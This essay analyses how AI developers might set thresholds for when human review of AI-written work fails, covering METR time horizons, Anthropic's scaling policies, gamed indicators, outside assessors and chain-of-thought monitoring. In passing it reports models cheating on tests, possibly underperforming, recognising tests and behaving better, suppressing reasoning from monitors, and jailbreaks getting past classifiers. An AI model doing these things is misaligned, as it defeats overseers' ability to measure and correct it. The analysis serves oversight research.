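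It is more measurable because METR has published its method and analysis code. But the limit of two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the length at which METR's measurements had become unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's distance from the limit depended heavily on how cheating was counted. If horizons double every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, the model was about 17 months from the limit with cheating counted as failure. With cheating counted as success, its horizon was over 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts at nearly seven working weeks, so it was less than six weeks from the limit or had already passed it.

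Even "two months" needs a definition. If it means working time, the limit is about 16 months of progress beyond a 16-hour horizon. If it means 60 days of 24 hours, the limit is 1,440 hours, which is about 23 months of progress beyond that horizon. Working time is the more natural reading, because METR measures how long people spend on a task.

METR's longer tasks may allow readings near 350 hours, but human times for such tasks are expensive to collect. Having three people each complete 20 two-month tasks would take ten person-years. METR could use experts' estimates instead, but a systematic error in those estimates would change the reading by the same factor.

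The limit might also come too late. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had reached a twofold acceleration by mid-July, when METR could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. Anyone who agrees with the post that a fivefold threshold is too late compared with Anthropic's has reason to worry, because the limit might have given no signal at that point. On the other hand, the halt could come before the ability that the limit is meant to represent, because a model could complete two-month programming tasks with clear tests and still choose poor research questions.

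The call for an outside judge is the strongest part of the proposal, though METR's present arrangements would not be enough. METR's public page covers released models, but developers use new models internally first. The page also had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 because of METR's limited capacity. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An official assessor would need access to internal models, enough staff to test all of them, and the right to publish its verdict.

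Outside reviewers can still make a difference without those powers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. In November, five days after METR published its investigation, Anthropic announced that it had met its twofold threshold, although the company had been preparing its own analysis.

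All of these proxies will also underestimate a model's capability if it performs below its real ability during the tests. A developer that uses one should state in advance which tasks and software the assessor will use, how to score cheating and how to treat a result beyond the range of the test. To apply the proxy to human evaluation, the developer also needs to measure how its own reviewers' detection rate changes with the proxy. Without those measurements, it doesn't know how a threshold of two months or a fivefold acceleration relates to the point at which its reviewers start missing too much.

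## Setting the level when the evidence is uncertain

A developer that has chosen an indicator still has to choose a level, and critics object that nobody knows enough to do so. Suppose one engineer expects reviewers to fail once models can complete 16-hour tasks, and another expects this at 100 hours. Both have reasonable arguments, as would anyone who picked a number in between. If the company commits to 32 hours, it cannot explain why 30 or 40 would be wrong. When a model approaches the limit, people who dislike the consequences will call the number arbitrary, with some justification, and the measurement may be too rough to show whether the model has crossed it. Meanwhile, outsiders will believe the company has located a danger when it has only guessed. These critics conclude that an honest developer would admit it doesn't know and judge each case on the evidence available at the time.

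### Uncertainty about the limit, the model and the harm

Part of the uncertainty is about where human evaluation fails. If reviewers get worse gradually, there is no detection rate at which they suddenly become useless, so choosing 80% over 78% is partly a matter of convention. Conventions can still work. In 2014 Scotland lowered its drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Neither figure is the exact point at which drivers become dangerous, but police can measure alcohol accurately, and drivers know what will happen if they exceed the limit.

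Uncertainty about whether a model or a team has reached the limit is a bigger problem, because a limit is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it. Small tests have large sampling errors, and a model's time horizon can be many times longer under one set of scoring rules than under another. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by running larger tests and setting the scoring rules in advance.

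Better tests of reviewers don't show how much harm the defects they miss will cause. If reviewers catch 78% of serious defects in training code, the other 22% may do little damage when later checks find nearly all of them, but could do very great damage if one is a backdoor that nobody finds. Other industries set limits despite disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey in which the accepted probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. But AI developers have few past accidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves. They recommend using the estimates to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those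 thresholds when deciding whether to proceed.

### What researchers and policy experts think of fixed limits

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of the interviewees were current or former staff of frontier AI companies. The interviews covered red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. These red lines concerned AI that automates AI research, not the failure of human evaluation, but many of the same difficulties arise. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even those in favour saw problems.

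One difficulty, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem, is that a precise limit tends to diverge from the risk it stands for. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a model might reach the score without being able to improve itself, which is the actual worry. A limit could instead refer to "autonomous self-improvement" directly, but nobody knows quite how to measure that. The gap between the limit and the risk should be smaller for human evaluation, at least for ordinary bugs, because planting defects directly tests whether people catch them.

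The researchers also worried about timing. One said that red lines could hold back beneficial development if set too early and be useless when needed if set too late. Another, who used to work at a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Someone applying a fixed rule can't consider circumstances, but also has less room to justify an exception. Having less room is most valuable when the evidence is unclear, because a manager who wants to continue can then usually find a reading that supports continuing.

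Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked. Common suggestions included compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more outside knowledge of the models they use internally. This would give outsiders evidence without anyone having to guess where a limit should be. But a company could report a lower detection rate every quarter and carry on as before. Another common suggestion was to maintain meaningful human oversight, but any duty to show that oversight works needs a pass mark.

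The interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many researchers accept those arguments. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned a larger group. In September and October 2024, 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for some of them:

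| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Weak model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| There should be several tiers of capability threshold | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
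| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |

The experts wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty, and they thought poorly of the tests and estimates available for applying them. In written comments, some also questioned whether thresholds were suitable for AI at all. The survey doesn't show how common that view was, because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask about it directly. They acknowledge that their wording may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

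Only one of the 98 statements divided the experts more than the one about pausing development at a capability threshold, and over a fifth of them neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The experts agreed much more strongly, with an average rating of 1.23, that a developer should add safeguards when its model exceeds a capability threshold. Many experts therefore seem willing to accept an uncertain threshold as a reason to add safeguards but not as a reason to stop development.

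### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic has had to apply a threshold without being able to tell whether its model had crossed it. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company came to adopt these safeguards. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards, but it had improved at some tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Because Anthropic wanted to be prepared and expected to need practice, it decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next, most advanced model, even if it had not established by then that the model needed it.

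Two findings about that model, Claude Opus 4, led the company to turn on the safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside specialists who tested it for dangerous abilities also said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

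Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not claim that it had. It noted that testing takes longer as a model gets closer to a threshold, and said it might return to the ordinary safeguards if they turned out to be enough. The new measures included programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block harmful information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to report ways around these programs, and limited how fast data could leave its systems to make the model harder to steal.

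Later evidence did not settle whether the safeguards had been necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, since a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company called its position a "zone of ambiguity".

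Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. Giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have had to come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. He expects a long period in which companies can't show that the risk is low and can't convince others that it is high.

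Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but it similarly concluded that its own doubts made its case weak. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Critics of naming a level can fairly cite this case as evidence that a threshold may fail to settle an argument. But the threshold was useful before the argument was settled, because Anthropic treated being unable to rule out the danger as reason enough to act. If it had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, it would have had no reason to act in May 2025, or even the following February. Anthropic says that the safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost, and Karnofsky believes that its models would be easier to misuse without something like the policy. It is less clear how much this improved safety.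 One commenter on his post, who reports having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject, guesses that about ten hours of effort is enough to get around the protections of practically any model.

A developer should get an answer more easily when testing its own reviewers than when testing for biological weapons risk, because it can plant defects for reviewers to find but can't ask people to build a weapon. More testing should shrink the zone of ambiguity for ordinary bugs, but the zone may stay as wide for sabotage as it was for biological weapons, because nobody knows what a deceptive model would try.

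### Acting before anyone is sure

Supporters of a named level reply that a developer who doesn't know where the danger begins should act earlier, or respond in stages over a range of levels. A stricter limit causes more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger safety margin when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry has a particularly cautious rule of this kind, under which an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

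A simple calculation shows how cautious a developer should be. Let *p* be the probability that human evaluation has failed, *C* the cost of acting when it hasn't, and *L* the extra loss from not acting when it has. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*C* and waiting costs *pL*. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the developer should act once the probability of failure exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose stopping work unnecessarily for a month costs $50 million and missing a failure costs $1 billion. If the probability of failure is 10%, waiting costs $100 million on average and acting costs $45 million. If it is 2%, waiting costs $20 million and acting costs $49 million.

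To turn this probability into a level, the developer has to state how unsure it is. In the earlier example, a forecast put the reviewers' point of failure at 32 hours on the time-horizon scale. The developer might think there is a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 16 and 64 hours, which is within a factor of two of the forecast. If it is less sure, it might widen that range to 8 to 128 hours. The table assumes that the possible errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve.

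| *L* compared with *C* | Act once the probability of failure exceeds | Level if the range is 16–64 hours | Level if the range is 8–128 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | 57 hours | 103 hours |
| Equal | 50% | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 5 times | 17% | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 20 times | 5% | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 times | 1% | 6 hours | about 1 hour |

A developer that knows less should act earlier if acting too late is the worse mistake. With *L* at 20 times *C*, doubling the width of the range, measured in doublings, lowers the level from 10 hours to three. If acting too early is the worse mistake, as in the top row, knowing less is a reason to wait longer. Uncertainty therefore supports an early trigger only if people already agree that being late is worse than being early.

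The calculation also supports using a range of levels, because some responses cost much less than others. Suppose that missing a failure would cost 100 times as much as adding a second reviewer, 20 times as much as an outside check and five times as much as a halt. If the developer's two-in-three range is 16 to 64 hours, it should add the reviewer at six hours, order the outside check at 10 hours and halt at 16 hours. The British nuclear industry uses a range in a similar way. According to Koessler and colleagues, it treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

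The formula allows only two choices, acting now or not acting at all, but a developer can also wait for another test. Waiting makes sense if the result will arrive soon and is likely to be clear. Anthropic's laboratory trial was neither quick nor clear, so waiting for it would have gained little. A developer can also lower *C* by choosing reversible measures, as Anthropic did when it kept the option of returning to its ordinary safeguards.

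### Disputed costs, false alarms and levels already passed

People who accept the formula can still disagree about its inputs. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would speed up and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He would therefore set *C* high for a pause even if he cared only about safety. Someone who fears that a sabotaged model could escape human control might set *L* at thousands of times *C*.

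The answer also depends on whose losses count. In the example, the company pays the $50 million for stopping, but most of the $1 billion loss may fall on other people. If the company would bear only $100 million of it, *L* is twice *C* from its point of view, and it will wait until the probability of failure reaches 33%. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies to set such limits. The trigger also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the $1 billion loss, *L* falls to ten times *C* and the trigger rises to about 9%.

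If a developer acts at a probability of 5% and its estimates are right, about 20 of every 21 alarms at that level will be false. The formula allows for this, since 20 false alarms at $50 million each cost as much as the one failure they help to prevent. But it assumes people will take the twentieth alarm as seriously as the first. Staff who have stopped work several times for no apparent reason may start looking for ways around the rule. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly see a slowdown on ambiguous evidence as crying wolf. If each false alarm costs the company another $50 million in lost credibility, *C* doubles and the trigger again rises to about 9%.

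The developer can lose less credibility by saying beforehand that it expects most alarms to be false, and by not presenting a precaution as proof of danger. Anthropic was careful about this in May 2025. Its candour protected it from accusations of exaggeration but gave other companies little reason to follow its example.

A cautious calculation can also produce a level that AI has already passed. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours. A developer that put *L* at 20 times *C* would find that the model had already passed its level, whether that level was 10 hours or three. If the developer believed its own figures, it would have to act immediately. It would also be tempted to revise its estimate of the costs until the level rose to 40 hours. Publishing the estimate before working out the level would at least make such a change visible.

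A developer can act immediately only if it is able to do what it has promised. Karnofsky describes how this became a problem for the levels above ASL-3. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require that models reaching the next thresholds be safe from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He also thinks such heavy consequences put pressure on the assessment itself.

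ASL-3 was demanding, but the company could tolerate adopting it and later finding it unnecessary. A commitment about human evaluation could set similarly tolerable requirements at its earliest levels, such as a second reviewer for AI-written training code. If it instead required the developer to halt all such work at a 5% probability of failure, the developer would probably abandon the commitment the first time it applied.

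## Gaming and pressure on assessors once consequences are attached

If a score of 79% halts a project and 81% does not, many people at the developer will want 81%. Critics of naming a level expect the developer to reach that score without improving its reviewers. They argue that a false score is worse than none because outsiders will believe it.

### Whether a gameable indicator is worse than none

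A developer that has committed to a level can game the measurement, for example by training reviewers on the kinds of defect that assessors usually plant. It can also reinterpret the test by deciding that the missed defects weren't serious or that the work fell outside the commitment. Both leave evidence that an outsider could find, such as missed defects that come to light later or a departure from the public text of the commitment.

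A developer that has not stated a level in advance can wait for its results and then choose a standard those results meet. Suppose it runs three independent tests of its reviewers, and an incompetent team has a 20% chance of passing each one. The team's chance of getting through is 20% if the developer named one test beforehand, but 49% if it can cite whichever test went best. An outsider who sees only that test has no other results to compare it with. The developer may be choosing honestly, since staff who believe that oversight works will tend to find the favourable test more convincing.

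Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how a stated level helps outsiders. Its policy then set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. METR found that Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company could not use its planned method of ruling the capability out and had gone ahead anyway. He thought the release was justified, but wrote in the second part that the process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for Opus 5.

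Later that month Anthropic replaced the threshold with its present one, a twofold acceleration of progress. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also stopped promising the "affirmative case" that the old threshold called for, which would have explained how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Work on the new policy had begun a year earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was escaping a threshold it was about to cross. But outsiders could see that a survey had replaced the tests and that the threshold had then changed. If the company had promised only to use good judgement, the survey would have looked like part of that judgement.

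Even if nobody cheats, a gameable indicator can do harm by drawing effort away from work that matters more. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky describes a mild case at Anthropic, where the company's security commitment led staff to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable choice, but worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements. A developer could similarly train its reviewers so heavily on planted backdoors that they pay less attention to misleading experimental results.

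An indicator that a developer can game is usually better than none, but only if outsiders can see more than the final score. The developer also has to keep collecting evidence that the commitment doesn't cover, or it may be misled by its own score.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Pressure can distort a finding even if nobody tampers with the test. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic staff knew that if they declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would require the company to pause or slow down alone. That could have damaged the company severely and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable findings as a result.

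Karnofsky later explained that he meant psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. Psychological pressure is harder to prevent because there is no improper order for an investigator to discover. A year earlier, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, had a similar worry. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he feared that models would acquire dangerous capabilities while companies made "half-spirited efforts" to argue that they hadn't.

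Karnofsky has a stake in this argument. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and the next month began pushing for the change he eventually led, and the pressure he describes is one of his main arguments for it. One commenter also complained that hardly anyone had mentioned his financial interest in Anthropic through marriage. Still, admitting that its risk findings were under pressure does not flatter the company, and his colleague Drake Thomas gives an account that agrees with his. Thomas, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, wrote that sharp thresholds with fixed consequences had distorted both incentives and judgement.

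A critic writing as aysja accepted Karnofsky's account but drew the opposite conclusion. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate risk, outsiders should doubt that the company can govern itself. Anthropic had instead removed the pause, aysja objected, which left it free to release dangerous models. Aysja also expected the temptation to return, because safety and commercial success will conflict more as AI improves. Karnofsky replied that stricter commitments aren't necessarily less reckless, and that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

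The critic is right that a pause is only one reason to want a reassuring finding, since customers, investors and regulators also react to bad ones. But Anthropic's later conduct gives Karnofsky's argument some support. As Williams and Freund describe the February policy, reaching the threshold for automated research committed the company mainly to pursuing safety goals it had already published. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached that threshold, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had triggered a pause. However, METR's investigation and the legal risk of a misleading prospectus may have influenced the declaration more than the milder consequence did.

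### What a commitment can get a company to do

Karnofsky also gives evidence that consequences can do good. He calls a commitment a forcing function when it makes a company do work it would otherwise put off. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer has tried to block.

Researchers prioritized building the classifiers that screen for such requests largely because the policy required strong protection. Deploying the classifiers then took cooperation from much of the company. Engineers had to fit them into products without making those products slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had triggered the filters, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes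 that a public goal backed by the leadership brought them together. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, because anyone who proposed weakening one knew that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Painter has seen a similar effect on hiring and budgets at other developers. Without a commitment, he says, leaders tend to see safety and security as worthwhile but separate from the product. With a commitment, a missing safeguard could delay the next model, so they have a commercial reason to fund the safeguard.

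It is less clear how much protection Anthropic gained. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, guessed that about ten hours of effort would defeat practically any model's protections. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. The researchers behind that example then said they had since got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work. They reported the method, and a patch followed. Forty hours is still not much for someone planning an attack, although repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the project deserved so much effort. His example is good evidence that a commitment can change what a company does, but weaker evidence about how much safer the result is.

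#### Achievable and unachievable targets

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. Anthropic could meet the jailbreak target, though it was hard, but could not meet the targets for the next thresholds, such as protection from state-backed hackers. For those later targets, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

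The target for the company's existing security level had a different problem, because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time they had. Others thought it excluded such employees, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard without its most prominent new measures. An ambiguous target is easy to game, since a company can announce the stricter interpretation and meet only the easier one.

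Achievability is a sensible test for a work plan but a poor one for a failure level. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of serious defects, and the developer needs them to catch 80% before it can safely rely on them. If better training could raise the rate to 70% by summer, a target of 70% would motivate the training team, but reaching it would not make it safe to rely on the reviewers. Similarly, Anthropic's new policy does not oblige the company to stop if its own goals fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry.

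Mowshowitz worries in thezvi that Anthropic will invest less in precautions without the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that a goal was public and had leadership's support. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to remain strong incentives, but says it is an open question whether they will be as powerful as the old commitments.

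### Graded consequences or a full stop

A developer has more reason to cheat when a slightly higher score would save it more money. Suppose its reviewers score 79%, and a score below 80% triggers a halt costing $50 million. Excluding a few missed errors on doubtful grounds could raise the score by one point and save the whole $50 million. If the developer instead had to add a $10 million safeguard for each of five thresholds it missed, from 84% down to 80%, the same one-point increase would save only $10 million. A developer that put the expected cost of being caught at $20 million would gain by cheating in the first case and lose in the second. In the second case, it could still save $50 million by inflating the score by five points, but that would be harder to hide.

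With several levels, people have more lines to argue about and may get used to crossing them. When Anthropic abandoned its fixed thresholds for a pause, Painter told *Time* magazine, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could build up slowly without any single moment that set off an alarm. A commitment can reduce this problem by keeping a full halt at the lowest level. The developer will be most tempted to cheat there, so the outside check should begin at a higher level, before the developer has a halt to avoid.

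The commitment also needs a consequence for tests that no longer give a useful answer. One rule would treat the threshold as crossed in such cases until an outside assessor finds otherwise. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have cleared Opus 4.6 with a staff survey, but harmless models would be penalised whenever the tests fell behind. The first consequence should therefore be temporary and fairly light, such as extra review while somebody prepares a better test.

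### Separating the finding from the decision

A developer can also reduce the pressure on assessors by having one group report what it found and another decide what to do. Similarly, Karnofsky expects Anthropic's Risk Reports to be more honest than its old safety documents because the reports only have to describe the risk, however high it is, whereas the old documents had to show that the company met a standard.

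This makes a bad finding easier to publish but also easier to ignore. Williams and Freund doubt that a company would cause as much alarm by reporting an unacceptable risk and still defending the model's release as it would by breaking a promise to pause. One commenter on Karnofsky's post noticed that Anthropic's policy requires the company to weigh risks against benefits in its reports, but doesn't require its leaders to base their decision on the result. They could accept that the risks are greater and release the model anyway.

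The commitment could close that gap by fixing a default consequence for each finding. If reviewers scored below 80%, the developer would stop accepting the work unless its board overruled the default and published its reasons. The assessors would then report only the score, and the board could not let the work continue by saying nothing. However, assessors can never be fully separated from the decision, because those who know that 79% means a halt will feel some of the pressure. A small company may also have too few qualified people to staff two independent groups.

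### Outside assessors

An assessor from outside the company has no project to protect and no colleagues whose work will stop. Outsiders can also notice weaknesses in the developer's reasoning. Painter distinguishes a report that explores what a model can do from one in which testers set increasingly hard tasks until the model fails. Only the second can show that a capability is missing, and a reader has to examine the tests closely to tell which kind a report is. He fears that companies will publish long evaluations that nobody with the necessary expertise reads.

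Outside assessors depend on the developer for access. The public version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 omits material that the company judged dangerous or commercially sensitive. An internal team and other technical staff could see this material, and Anthropic said it would share it with some external reviewers. Anthropic therefore chose both what to remove and which outsiders could check the removals. It may have chosen well, but a developer that wanted a favourable review could use the same powers to get one.

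According to Williams and Freund, the February policy requires outside review only when a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in strategically important fields and Anthropic considers its own report significantly redacted. They conclude that the company will meanwhile be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky concedes that the capability threshold for review should ideally be lower, and says the company is seeking regular reviews before they are required. He is cautious because a reviewer chosen for its independence has great credibility, and if it reached an unreasonable conclusion, Anthropic would find it hard to argue back without revealing confidential details.

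Assessors can also depend on the developer for money. An assessor that the developer hires has reason to avoid a verdict that could lose it the next contract. Using non-profits instead doesn't remove the problem. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees belong to the same social circles as many AI safety researchers, and could become major donors to the non-profits best able to review the company. One commenter, with Claude's help, roughly estimated that these donations could increase yearly spending on AI safety about tenfold. Even an organisation that took no money from Anthropic might hesitate to offend the people funding much of its field.

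METR has a further conflict of interest because it advises many developers on writing their safety policies, as Painter acknowledges. An organisation that helped to design a threshold may be reluctant to call it useless. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that advisers can still be critical, but a commitment shouldn't rely on an assessor's character.

Developers could instead pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, which a public body could use to appoint assessors for fixed terms. The assessors would have guaranteed access and the right to publish, and they would risk less income by giving a harsh verdict. But the fund would require a law or an agreement between rivals, and it would not increase the number of people with the right skills, most of whom work for developers or may want to. Karnofsky thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular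 company's risk practices, so the public body might appoint the assessors and leave the verdict to them.

Rivals and employees can provide some scrutiny in the meantime. Noam Brown of OpenAI publicly criticised Anthropic's grounds for ruling out dangerous research capabilities. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they see only what the developer publishes. Employees see more. At Anthropic, staff with ordinary clearance can read unredacted Risk Reports and report violations through an anonymous channel. But employees may own shares in the company, and those who complain publicly may have to give up their jobs.

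### Undisclosed test items

If the developer doesn't know which errors an assessor will plant, it can't train its reviewers on those errors. Secrecy may also be necessary to keep the AI from learning how the tests work. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* warned that published detection methods and thresholds could become training material for the systems they are meant to control. A model that had learned how assessors disguise planted errors might recognise a test and behave better until it was over.

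If the hidden errors are kept secret, though, outsiders can't tell whether they were fair, and an assessor could make a test too easy or too hard without anyone noticing. Reviewers will also recognise some of the errors after the test, and if they use the developer's own AI tools, the developer will have copies of everything they examined. The assessor therefore needs new errors each time, which is expensive when only a few specialists can write convincing ones. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the failure level in advance, keep the errors secret during the test, and release them once they are too old to use again, so that another assessor could check whether they were fair.

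### Several indicators at once

A developer will find it harder to game several indicators if cheating on one makes another worse. For example, reviewers who reject more of everything raise their detection rate, but they also raise their false-alarm rate.

Requiring a pass on every indicator also prevents a team from choosing afterwards which one counts. In the earlier example, an incompetent team had a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, but it has only a 0.8% chance of passing all three. However, a competent team that passes each test 95% of the time will pass all three only 86% of the time, so about one competent team in seven will fail.

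These figures depend on the tests being independent. A developer can easily undermine that by sending only its best reviewers, which will improve its detection rate, false-alarm rate and comprehension audit results together. Three good results would then be little more reassuring than one, and more tests of the same reviewers would not help. At least one indicator should therefore come from people or records that the developer didn't select, such as reports of defects that other teams found after the work was in use.

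## Assumptions that go out of date

The lock-in objection is that a commitment can stop making sense even if the developer measures its reviewers honestly, because it depends on assumptions about which work will be hard to evaluate, which tools reviewers will have and which safeguards will help. If AI develops differently, the developer may have to stop work that people can evaluate well, or may go on keeping a promise that no longer protects anyone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls any rigid commitment a "double-edged sword". It makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise it gets in the way of doing the right thing.

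The damage depends on which part of the commitment is out of date. If the trigger is outdated, the developer stops too early or too late. If a safeguard is outdated, the developer may think it is protected when it isn't, or may put effort into the wrong protection.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that models have to put long chains of reasoning into this text, so a monitor that reads it can notice misbehaviour. The monitor is often another AI model that alerts people to suspicious passages, which makes this a form of assisted evaluation. One contributor to an online discussion of the paper raised the lock-in objection early, warning against relying too heavily on features of models that depend on current training methods.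 The contributor would not have been surprised if people could no longer follow models' reasoning in a few years.

OpenAI's findings on chain-of-thought monitorability changed within nine months. In December 2025, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' control over their own reasoning was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk". In September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

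To measure how well models control their reasoning, OpenAI told them to reason in unnatural ways, such as using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about sunlight crossing a desk and still answered correctly. A model that can do this might also be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, although the ability doesn't show that it would.

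Astra also wrote less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and could do many more tasks without writing any. Monitors given only its actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors given both its actions and its reasoning generally did worse. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may still leave a readable trace on tasks that need a lot of thought.

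The change is not the same everywhere. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Google DeepMind found its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones. But the company still considered the model's reasoning legible, and found that the model had no more control over reasoning of a given length than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

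#### What a commitment from 2025 would have done

Suppose a developer had promised in December 2025 to accept AI-written training code only if a monitor had read the model's reasoning. By September 2026 it could have kept that promise fully while the reasoning gave the monitor less and less information. This commitment would have been too permissive, and it could have done harm by reassuring people. If the developer had instead promised to stop when a monitor reading only the reasoning caught fewer than 80% of planted defects, it might have had to stop even though other monitoring made up for the loss. That commitment would have been too cautious and caused some unnecessary delay.

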